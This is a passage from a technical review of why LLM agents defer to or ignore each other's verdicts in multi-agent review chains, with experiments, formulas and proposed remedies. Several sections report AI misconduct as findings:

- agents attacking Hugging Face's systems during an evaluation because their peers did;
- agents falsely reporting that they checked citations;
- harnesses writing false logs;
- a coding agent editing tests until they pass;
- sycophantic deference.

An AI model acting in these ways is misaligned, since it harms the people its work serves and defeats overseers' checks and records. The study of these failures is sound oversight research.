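An account of deference also has to explain why models sometimes don't change their position. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve agents each received the full case file and the personality of one of the film's characters. They debated in turns and voted every twelve turns until they all agreed or three votes in a row brought no change.

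Ersoz ran the trial 18 times, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama 4 Scout, and 17 of the runs ended without a verdict. The other, with Llama, ended in acquittal. The table shows how many votes changed per run, on average over three runs:

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven jurors start at guilty, one at not guilty | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |
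| Starting votes, plus advice to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The 17 hung juries are weaker evidence of stubbornness than they seem, because a verdict required unanimity. If each of the eleven jurors had an independent 80% chance of being persuaded, all eleven would be persuaded only 9% of the time. The number of changed votes is better evidence, and GPT-4o's jurors hardly ever changed theirs. But their instructions described one juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" and another as a bigot with no interest in evidence, so a model that plays such a part well will look stubborn. There was also no human jury for comparison.

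Ersoz suggests that heavier preference training made GPT-4o rigid. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the details of that training and the two models differ in many other ways. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training may make models give too much weight to opposing advice. If preference training causes both, something else must determine which effect is stronger in a given situation.

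How often GPT-4o defers depends heavily on the situation. As a juror, it almost never changed its vote, but in the latitude experiment it changed its answer 84% of the time when it received opposing advice, even though it could still see its first answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found one cause of stubbornness by showing models their own earlier answers. After blank advice, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when the answer was visible, although seeing it added no new information. GPT-4o changed 35% of its answers after blank advice when it couldn't see them, and 0.7% when it could. The test with even numbers shows that the models weren't simply copying. The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, so the models were sticking to the answer because it was presented as their own.

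The researchers combined these influences in one formula, which in simplified form is:

*final confidence in the first answer (log odds) = constant + a × initial confidence + b × advice + c × (1 if the first answer is visible, otherwise 0)*

The formula gives opposing advice a larger weight, *b*, than supporting advice. The value of *c* was 1.35, enough to raise a confidence of 50% to 79%. The formula was fitted to trivia questions, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths problems. It covers both deference and stubbornness because a visible answer and opposing advice push the model in opposite directions. It would need further terms for the source's credibility and for the role the model has been told to play. It describes what the model does but doesn't explain why *b* and *c* have the values they do.

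Under the formula, a decider's notes should matter in the merge case. A decider that has written "unsafe: session check missing" is more likely to hold its position if it can still see the note when the reviewer's approval arrives. If the software has cut the note to save space, the decider may come to agree with the reviewer. The note would have the same effect if the decider's judgment were wrong, and a reviewer may hold to its first impression in the same way. In the title of a later paper, Kumaran (2026) claims that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

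### Evidence from inside the models

Several explanations often fit the same behaviour, so researchers have started to look for the components that produce it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on questions with and without a user's false opinion, and kept only the questions where the opinion changed the model's answer. They then copied the output of individual heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restored the right answer, that head had been carrying the opinion's influence.

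Replacing the output of four attention heads cut the rate of false answers from 100% to 13.5%. The user's opinion started to have an effect around layer 12, while the answer began to form only at layer 17. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so the heads weren't just copying a word. But only four of the ten were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some of the other heads involved in that case seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

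This fits the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues found, and so does a comparison with the base model. Seven of the ten heads that mattered most for stated opinions in the tuned model were already among the top ten in the base model, but the ten had more than twice the effect in the tuned model that they had in the base model. Later training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining created.

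In two small models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported deference to mistaken users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also followed experts, reference works and tools less, including when these would have corrected a mistake. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers instead selected the weights that most supported following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two kinds of deference rely on some of the same weights but are far from identical.

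The mechanism may also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions in a fairly unified way, while Llama 3.1 8B keeps them more separate.

All this work concerns how models with at most 12 billion parameters respond to users and quoted sources, not to reviewer agents. It supports the view that models respond to claims in general, and that post-training strengthens the response. It doesn't show how a model's own doubt changes how much an opinion influences it, what leads a model to check a claim, or which components make it stick to an answer it can see is its own. Studying a finished model's components also can't settle whether deference began as a good habit, because that depends on how often the claims and objections in its training data were right.

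## How deference turns two checks into one

A second agent that decides after a reviewer has reported may catch flaws the reviewer missed. How much protection this adds depends on how often the second agent checks for flaws itself.

Suppose the reporter misses a share *r* of unsafe changes, and the decider would miss a share *s* if it read the code. If either can stop a change, an unsafe change goes live only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for a share *r* × *s* of unsafe changes. With *r* at 10% and *s* at 20%, the pair misses 2%.

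Now suppose that the decider adopts a share *d* of the reporter's wrong approvals without checking. Those flaws go live for certain. In the remaining cases, the decider reads the code and still misses a share *s*:

*share of unsafe changes the pair misses = r × (d + (1 − d) × s)*

| Wrong approvals adopted unchecked (*d*) | Pair misses | Flaws the decider stops, per 1,000 unsafe changes |
|---|---|---|
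| 0% | 2.0% | 80 |
| 25% | 4.0% | 60 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 40 |
| 75% | 8.0% | 20 |
| 95% | 9.6% | 4 |

At 95% deference, the pair does barely better than the reviewer alone, which misses 10%. Improving the decider so that *s* falls from 20% to 5% would still leave the pair missing 9.5%, while halving the reviewer's miss rate would cut the pair's to 4.8%. The reviewer has become a single point of failure, meaning that its error is enough to make the whole system fail.

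Only the wrong approvals count towards *d*, so a decider that checks rarely can still do well if it picks the right cases. Suppose it opened the code for a tenth of all approvals, and that tenth included 60% of the wrong ones. Then *d* would be 40% and, with the rates used here, the pair would miss 5.2%. Confident wording is a poor guide to which approvals to check. The reviewer in the merge case writes "certainly" in 70% of its wrong approvals, so a decider that checked only the approvals without that word would have a *d* of 70%, and the pair would miss 7.6%.

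### Mistakes that both agents make

The 2% figure assumes that a flaw the reporter misses is no harder than usual for the decider to find. If the two agents' misses have a correlation of φ, then even a decider that reads everything leaves more flaws in place:

*share both miss = r × s + φ × √(r(1 − r) × s(1 − s))*

With the same rates and a correlation of 0.3 between the agents' errors, both agents miss 5.6% of unsafe changes instead of 2%. Agents with independent errors would also both miss 5.6% if the decider adopted 45% of wrong approvals unchecked. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest these rates allow, the decider misses every flaw that the reporter misses. Deference adds to the effect of correlated errors, so at a correlation of 0.3 and a *d* of 50%, both agents miss 7.8%.

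Copies of one model behave alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to make something impressive, and over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic infers that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. But a branch name has no right answer, so these cases don't show how strongly two reviewers' missed flaws correlate.

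A search for security holes gives some reason to expect less than total overlap. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects in two ways. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 vulnerabilities. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings found 266, but only 12 of them were among the 21. The group therefore missed nine that the same model had found when organised differently, even though it used about four times as many tokens. (It chose where to look, so it may never have opened the relevant files.)

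### When each reviewer sees the verdicts before its own

Reviewers who read the code independently can still give dependent verdicts. Suppose several reviewers examine a change in turn and post only "safe" or "unsafe". Each reviewer's own reading is right 70% of the time, and the change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

The first reviewer posts what it found. If the second found the opposite, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume it posts its own finding. But if the first two both post "safe", the third has two findings for "safe" and at most one, its own, against, so it should post "safe" whatever it found. The fourth reviewer gets no new evidence from that verdict, so it is in the same position as the third, and so is every reviewer after it.

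The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this pattern in 1992, and it is now usually called an *information cascade*. Here a cascade starts once one verdict is two ahead of the other. If each reading is right with probability *p*,

*chance that the cascade is wrong = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)*

If each reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, reviewers who defer to earlier verdicts will settle on the wrong one 15.5% of the time, and adding more reviewers doesn't reduce that rate. A majority of eleven reviewers who couldn't see each other's verdicts would be wrong only 7.8% of the time.

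Each reviewer in this example applies Bayes' rule correctly, so none of them over-defers. The danger is that a decider will count eleven approvals as eleven pieces of evidence when they may contain only two. A cascade is also fragile because it can contain so little evidence, and one failing test should end it if a reviewer posts the result.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* looked for cascades among seven agents that judged 448 fact-checked claims and exchanged verdicts over several rounds. At a setting that favoured peers, GPT-3.5 agents were right 70% of the time when each had two neighbours and 75% when each saw all the others, so more contact helped on average. It also led to faster agreement. But in GPT-4o groups, more contact and less self-reliance produced more high-confidence errors, which the researchers call "wrong-but-sure cascades". A fixed formula determined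 how much each agent's peers counted, so the experiment shows more about the effects of applying such a formula to models' stated confidence than about how readily the models would defer on their own.

Groups can also go wrong when every member judges its own evidence correctly. Suppose four agents all have the same three facts favouring option A, and each also has a different private fact favouring option B. If all the facts carry equal weight, each agent has three for A and one for B, so all four vote for A. Together, though, they have four facts for B and three for A. An agent that read only the four verdicts would wrongly choose A, and the unanimous vote would make that choice look well supported.

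Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, described earlier, had this structure. With most models, the groups usually chose the worse option even though the agents could discuss it before voting. Anthropic notes that research on human groups has found the same pattern. It also reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but the models tended not to act on this unless prompted.

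### How senior agents treat the reports they receive

RI-Bench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how a decider handles reports. Eight models played conference chairs, who had to weigh reviewers' arguments; judges, who had to verify lawyers' claims against the record; and parliamentary committees, which had to relay witnesses' evidence along with its limits. The researchers wrote the reviewers', lawyers' and witnesses' material in advance and changed one part of it while keeping the rest of the case the same. The models could open every file in the case, and in the median episode they did. Across 12,392 episodes, the prompt either gave only the role and task or also listed the role's duties.

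| Duty | Failure | Role and task only | With duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh | Decision follows three vague reviews against the historical outcome | 48% (models: 20–71%) | 28% (19–36%) |
| Verify | Ruling states a planted error as fact | 3% (0–7%) | 3% (0–7%) |
| Relay | Report cites a witness's claim without either of its two limitations | 47% (20–65%) | 33% (20–61%) |

The planted errors concerned facts such as what the lower court had decided. Three of the eight models accounted for 81 of the 111 rulings that adopted an error. Listing the judge's duties didn't make judges adopt errors less often, but it raised the share of rulings that pointed out the error from 9% to 25%, and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. This could help readers of the ruling, because a judge that states the right fact without mentioning the error leaves no record that the lawyer got it wrong.

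For the relay task, the researchers took one important claim from each of two witnesses and attached two limitations to each claim, such as a small sample or a single region. When the prompt listed the duties, the chairs cited more of these claims and kept more of the limitations. Among claims cited under both prompts, the share that lost both limitations fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement didn't come only from citing different claims. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B didn't improve.

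In the weighing task, the models' own disagreement with the historical decision accounts for 31 of the 48 points on average, as measured by showing them the paper alone. The models varied widely, however. Opus went against the historical decision 20% of the time with or without the reviews, so there is no sign that the vague majority influenced it. GLM-5.3 did so 25% of the time with the paper alone and 71% with the reviews. In a smaller test with four models, the majority's influence grew with its size, from 28% of decisions when reviews were split two to one, to 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

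Listing the duties removed the excess over the paper-only rate, but it also made the chairs less willing to follow a good majority. When three detailed reviews supported the historical decision, agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%. If we treat the historical decision as correct, *d′* falls from about 2.4 to 1.9, so the prompt seems to have made the chairs stricter without making them better at telling good majorities from bad ones. (A rate of 99% is too close to the ceiling for the first figure to be precise.)

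Following the vague majority may not always have been a mistake. In a pilot check of four papers, one machine-learning annotator judged the majority's side better grounded overall on all four, and a second did so on three. However, the annotators found the lone dissenter's individual points accurate more often than a majority reviewer's.

The court and parliament rates depend heavily on who does the labelling. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned the labels, and three people then labelled a sample of 100 rulings and 100 reports. Based on the people's majority labels, the rate of lost limitations in the sample was 47%, the same as Gemini's figure, but individual annotators' rates ranged from 14% to 85%. In the court sample, the majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 adopted errors that Gemini had marked, so the true adoption rate may be lower than 3%. With one annotator's labels, both the rise in named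 errors and the fall in lost limitations disappear. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, and even the effects of the prompt are uncertain in these two tasks.

General capability didn't predict which models would do well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but last on the average of the three duties, while Opus ranked first on both.

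### Why agreement doesn't prove deference

The second chair's agreement with the first in 933 of 944 cases, or 98.8%, doesn't put *d* near 100%, because some of it could have come about without deference. If the two chairs would reach the same decision separately in a share *a* of cases, then

*share of agreement = d + (1 − d) × a*

If *a* were 80%, the second chair would have to defer 94% of the time to produce the observed agreement. If *a* were 95%, it would have to defer 77% of the time, and if *a* were 98.8%, it would not have to defer at all.

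Another part of the study suggests that *a* could be high. The same models judged 119 papers in separate episodes, once with the detailed reviews on the majority's side and once with them on the minority's. The final decision was the same in 691 of 711 pairs (97%). Nothing passed between the two episodes, so near-total agreement can arise without any deference. Models may find it easier to agree on these papers, though, because they came with their real review scores, which usually favoured the historical decision.

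The second chair changed 11 of 944 recommendations, so it could have corrected at most 11 mistakes, whether it was copying the recommendations or checking them and making the same mistakes. When the prompt listed its duties and told it to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, it disagreed in 48 of 939 cases, 28 of them from Qwen. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because a decider that copies needs a reason to check the recommendation, but more checking won't help if it already checks and makes the same mistake.

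An experimenter could separate deference from independent agreement by running the second chair without the first chair's recommendation and counting how often the decisions match. Reversing the recommendation while leaving the paper and reviews unchanged would be a more direct test, because any decisions that reversed with it would be due to deference.

### When everything passes through one agent

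A decider with many reporters can lose accuracy by trusting them too much or too little. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested this with a hub agent and six reporters. The hub read the reports and formed its own judgment. Software then combined all seven judgments, weighting each by its stated confidence and multiplying the hub's weight by a number α and each reporter's by 1 − α.

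If all seven are equally confident, an α of 0.5 gives the hub one vote in seven, and four opposing reporters can overrule it. At 0.75, it takes five. With GPT-4o, the final answer was right 69% of the time when only the reporters' judgments counted, 77% at an α of 0.5, 82% at 0.75 and 77% when only the hub's judgment counted. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 also did best at 0.75. These hubs did best when they took the reporters seriously but gave way only to a large majority. (Even when only its own judgment counted, the hub had already read the reports, so this setting doesn't show how it would do alone.)

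The choice of hub mattered more than we might expect, given that the hub was only one agent in seven. With one branch of GPT-4o reporters and one of GPT-3.5 reporters, accuracy was 82% with a GPT-4o hub and 77% with a GPT-3.5 hub. The GPT-3.5 hub's decisions matched those of 81% of the GPT-3.5 reporters but only 69% of the GPT-4o reporters, even though the GPT-4o reporters were more accurate.

The researchers suggest that hubs more readily accept reasoning that resembles their own. But copies of one model would agree more often even without influencing each other, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and the hub's dependence on copies of its own model may differ in newer ones.

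### What records of failed runs add

Researchers also look for failed checks in the logs of ordinary multi-agent runs. The best-known collection is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. These are grouped under faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor task verification.

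*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 23.5% of failures to verification: 9.1 points to incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result, 8.2 to missing or incomplete verification, and 6.2 to stopping too early. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they have changed between revisions of MAST, as *Maat* (2026) points out, and come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

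*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same categories to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap follows almost by definition, because an agent that approves its final answer in a failed run has usually approved a wrong one. The category also includes agents that misjudge their own work, so it doesn't measure deference to others.

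Later work describes failures closer to those in this section. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes of wrong answers. It studied only discussions that ended wrongly, so it can't show how often groups recover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in a fixed sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. In another case, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view.

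*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations and held private files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent refetching a document or rerunning a query to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent filed a conclusion with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only what another agent had quoted from those outlets. In other runs, an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a source, and the whole team stopped trying to reach it.

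Some of these agents may have had no way to check. In one family of scenarios, only one agent could browse the web, and the design kept the others from accessing the private files. The researchers also relied partly on automated tagging, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself performs the check. The formula at the start of this section gives a slightly different result for one reporter and one decider. If the decider never checks, the pair is as reliable as the reporter, even when the decider would have judged better. With several reporters, the system can be less reliable than the least reliable of them. If an answer depends on three unchecked reports, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, all three are right only 73% of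 the time.

The same runs include the opposite failure. In one, a security agent correctly marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

Public incidents offer little direct evidence of agents adopting each other's verdicts. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. They were following their peers' actions rather than a verdict, since no reviewer had told them that the attack was acceptable. Anderson adds that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to one another. If that is right, training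 that makes agents easier to coordinate may also make them worse at checking each other.

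## Ways to make a deciding agent weigh verdicts better

A remedy for over-deference can look successful when it only makes the deciding agent accept fewer verdicts. Researchers can use d′ to check whether the agent has become better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but they must test the agent on both kinds, which several of the studies below did not do.

### Recording a judgment before reading the verdict

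The software withholds the reviewer's report until the decider has examined the change and written down its own verdict with reasons, then shows the report alongside what the decider wrote. This is meant for deciders that never look at the code and for those that drop a sound objection once they read an approval. Reading the change before the report also matters because early contributors can have too much influence on a discussion, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns.

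Letting a deciding agent see its own earlier answer can make it much less likely to defer. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a majority on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Three of the four models tested held to their answers more when they could see them, but Llama gave in less when its answer was hidden, so developers should test this on their own deciding agent.

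A visible note makes the deciding agent more likely to keep its own judgment, right or wrong, so the agent can only get better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones through the reading it does before it writes the note.

Reasoning before answering may help an agent weigh verdicts better. In an experiment by Soffer and colleagues where the majority was always wrong, reasoning halved conformity. When models reasoned, larger ones and those that could solve the tasks alone conformed less, while without reasoning neither size nor ability predicted conformity across the twelve models.

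An agent required to look at the evidence can also ignore what it finds. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data. Splitting the work among several agents raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 37 to 47 points on benchmarks where it often answered without using a tool. When the researchers instead forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many tool calls as the group, it closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent ran one action and then repeated the answer it had given before looking. Requiring the agent to write a note quoting the lines it relies on would make the check harder to fake.

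The deciding agent still needs to see the report eventually. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents that could see the full earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time on one dataset, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't.

### Replacing stated confidence with a track record

The software can record each verdict with its stated confidence, the kind of change reviewed and, once known, the outcome. If 170 of the reviewer's last 200 "certain" verdicts were right, the software shows the decider "85%" instead of "certain" on the next one. This corrects for overconfidence without changing the reviewer.

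The 85% is only an estimate. With 200 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. Under the costs used earlier, the decider needs to be 94.4% sure to skip checking, so it should still check. If the record were 17 right out of 20, the interval would run from 64% to 95%, and the decider would know little about the true accuracy.

Perfect short records are the most misleading. Laplace's rule of succession guards against them by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

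*estimated reliability = (right verdicts + 1) / (all verdicts + 2)*

A reviewer that has been right five times out of five gets an estimated accuracy of 86%, not 100%. It would need 16 right verdicts in a row to reach 94.4%, and 178 to reach the level at which the decider should merge login code without checking it.

Statisticians call the method in this example histogram binning, because it groups verdicts by stated confidence and gives each group its past success rate. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *A* and *B*:

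*recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × stated confidence + B))*

If past results gave an *A* of 4 and a *B* of −2, a stated 95% would become 86% and a stated 60% would stay at 60%. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, applied Platt scaling and binning to the confidence that debating models reported. Platt scaling gave higher accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.5 points. Binning may have done worse partly because it gives many answers the same score, and their software broke ties at random.

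Neither method can separate verdicts that arrive with the same confidence. If the reviewer says "certain" every time, the decider now reads "85%" every time, which makes it more cautious but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Splitting the record by kind of change can help. Suppose 97 of 100 "certain" verdicts on code style were right, but only 73 of 100 on security. The total is still 170 of 200, but the decider now has a reason to treat the two kinds differently. However, each kind has a smaller sample, so the interval for style (about 92% to 99%) is now too wide to determine whether to check.

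A reviewer's record also becomes inaccurate if nobody looks for errors. If the software counts every merge without a complaint as a success, the reviewer's score will be too high until flaws surface, which can take months. Someone therefore has to audit a random sample of verdicts, including ones the decider would otherwise accept. The record should restart when a developer replaces the model behind the reviewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes signed receipts that state who completed which task, when and to what specification. With those details, a decider could leave out entries that are old or concern different work.

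### Citing evidence the decider can open

A reviewer can be required to attach to each claim something that the decider can open, such as the lines it read or the output of a test, so that no verdict rests only on the reviewer's word. *RAILS* (2026), a design for commerce between agents, describes an agent that drafts a contract and reports that it checked every cited authority, although one of the cited cases doesn't exist. A record from a citations database exposes the error. The design treats an agent's report on itself as the weakest basis for accepting work.

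*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evidence such as code diffs and test results, which don't depend on a model's account of what it did. It also warns that an agent can alter what is being evaluated. For example, a coding agent might edit a test until it passes.

A decider may also misjudge the evidence it has. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs written by agent harnesses, the software that runs agents' tool calls. Five harnesses ran fourteen coding tasks. Three models then read the logs, named the fault that each run had dealt with, and quoted the passages they relied on. A program identified who had written each passage and counted a citation as corroborated if it led to anything other than the agent's own words, even output that the harness itself had filed.

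| Examiner | Named the fault | Citations actually corroborated | Citations it called corroborated | Altered logs it flagged | Clean logs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points, and between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted weren't in the material. Yet they usually named the right fault when they had the logs, compared with at most 17% of runs without them. A decider can therefore reach a correct conclusion while badly misjudging how well the evidence supports it.

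The last two columns come from a test in which the researchers carefully changed one item in each of 115 logs. Gemini flagged the most altered logs, but mainly because it flagged logs more readily. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished altered logs from clean ones, was about 1.2, compared with 1.6 for Sonnet and 0.8 for DeepSeek. People did no better than Sonnet. At least two of the three annotators flagged 37% of altered logs and 10% of clean ones.

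The remedy that worked was a second log, kept outside the harness by separate software. It recorded every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two logs. In 84 runs with a model from a third company, using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the clean logs. In an earlier set of runs, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers added exemptions.

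The second log also exposed a gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. By contrast, when Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records, the harness's own tamper-proof seal verified all 28, because a seal shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was written.

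The second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, though 1.08 times would have been enough. Giving it to the examiners barely changed how often they named the fault, so software has to compare the logs. The method detects false logs, so it can miss a wrong verdict, such as an honest mistake about login code, when the log records it accurately.

### Spending checks where they can change the decision

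If checks cost money, a designer should put them where they prevent the most harm. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of agents in which every step must succeed. If a step succeeds with probability *r* and a check catches a share *v* of its errors, then

*success rate after the check = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − v)*

If three steps succeed 95%, 95% and 70% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain succeeds 63% of the time. A check that catches 90% of errors raises this to 88% if it covers the weak step, but only to 66% if it covers one of the strong ones. Even if the failures are related, the chain with a check on the weak step succeeds at least 87% of the time, because the remaining failure rates add up to 13%.

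The result depends on how good the checker is. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the added verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers it received. If a code checker did as badly, a check after a "certainly safe" verdict would save 0.106 × 0.13 × 100, or 1.4, and cost 5. With Astra, the verifier was too strict. On 15.5% of the tasks in one benchmark, it kept rejecting usable evidence until the planning agent gave up. So a developer should measure how many errors a checker catches and how many good answers it blocks before adding it.

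Some systems use stated confidence to decide how much work a question needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that sends each query to the cheapest agent whose confidence clears a threshold. Such a rule would skip further checks on the 63 unsafe changes that the reviewer in the merge case called "certainly" safe. *RAILS* instead reserves intensive checks for high-stakes work. Stakes are a safer guide because a designer can usually estimate the harm from a mistake, such as a broken login page, without asking the reviewer.

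### Telling the decider its duties

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the prompt. Basta and colleagues instruct the model to treat insistence or claimed status as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change it only if a specific argument holds up. Such prompts may mainly raise the model's threshold for deferring, since the duty prompts in the conference experiment by Xie and colleagues made the chairs less willing to follow good majorities as well as vague ones.

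A stricter decider may be worth having where mistakes have serious consequences, but the developer should test the prompt on good verdicts too. Software can also check whether the agent took a specific action named in the prompt, such as opening the cited file, but not whether it followed an instruction to "decide independently."

### Training on peers' history

A developer can also train a decider to use its peers' track records. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, began by showing that ordinary training doesn't achieve this. They gave small models a question, two peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

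The researchers tested what the models had learned by swapping the peers on the last question, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have adopted that answer. Yet when Qwen2.5 3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy on maths fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had mostly judged the current answers and ignored the peers' records.

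When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% if it saw only their answers. The same model got 64.9% after training without peers. It had learned to pick between two answers, and not to notice when both were bad. (The percentages suggest a test of only 37 problems, but a fall to 5.4% is too large to be chance.)

Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) makes the model assess its peers before it sees the current question:

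1. The model reads only the history, which contains earlier questions and each peer's answers but no answer key.
2. It summarises how reliable each peer has been and names the one it trusts most.
3. The software removes the history and gives the model this summary, the current question and the peers' new answers.
4. The model gives its own answer.
5. During training, the model earns one reward for naming the reliable peer and a separate one for answering correctly.

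Separating the steps keeps the model from choosing a favourite based on the current answers. Adding the reward for naming the peer, without separating the steps, lowered Qwen's maths accuracy with bare answers from 73.0% to 62.2%. Using both the separation and the reward raised it to 81.1%.

The main tests used four peers and two sets of questions, the general MMLU-Pro and the harder, scientific GPQA. In the more difficult version, one peer defended the right answer while three argued for subtly wrong ones. The researchers trained only the two smallest models and took the others through the steps with prompts. Except for the last column, the figures are for MMLU-Pro, with the peers' reasoning visible:

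| Model | Alone | With peers but no history | With ECL | With ECL, reliable peer swapped | Gain from ECL on GPQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% | – | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 10.0 |
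| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% | – | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% | – | 5.0 |

Every model did better with ECL than with the same peers and no history, though the test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so a 2.5-point gain on GPQA is a single question. The models had both right and wrong answers to choose from every time, so they must have become better at choosing between them, not just harder to persuade.

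Zhou and colleagues take the drop after the swap as evidence that the models now use the record, which is fair. But relying on the record also gives a decider a new weakness. If a developer quietly replaced a trusted reviewer with a worse model, most of these deciders would accept its verdicts and make mistakes they could have avoided alone. GPT-5-mini's drop was much smaller, perhaps because it did more checking of its own. A profile of the peers also offers little protection when all of them are wrong, since even the most reliable one then gives bad advice. The researchers tested that case on models trained without the separate steps.

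Gains were smaller when the peers were four ordinary models of different strengths. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got one more MMLU-Pro question right, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.5 points lower on GPQA. The strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, so its answers gave the Gemini models little new information.

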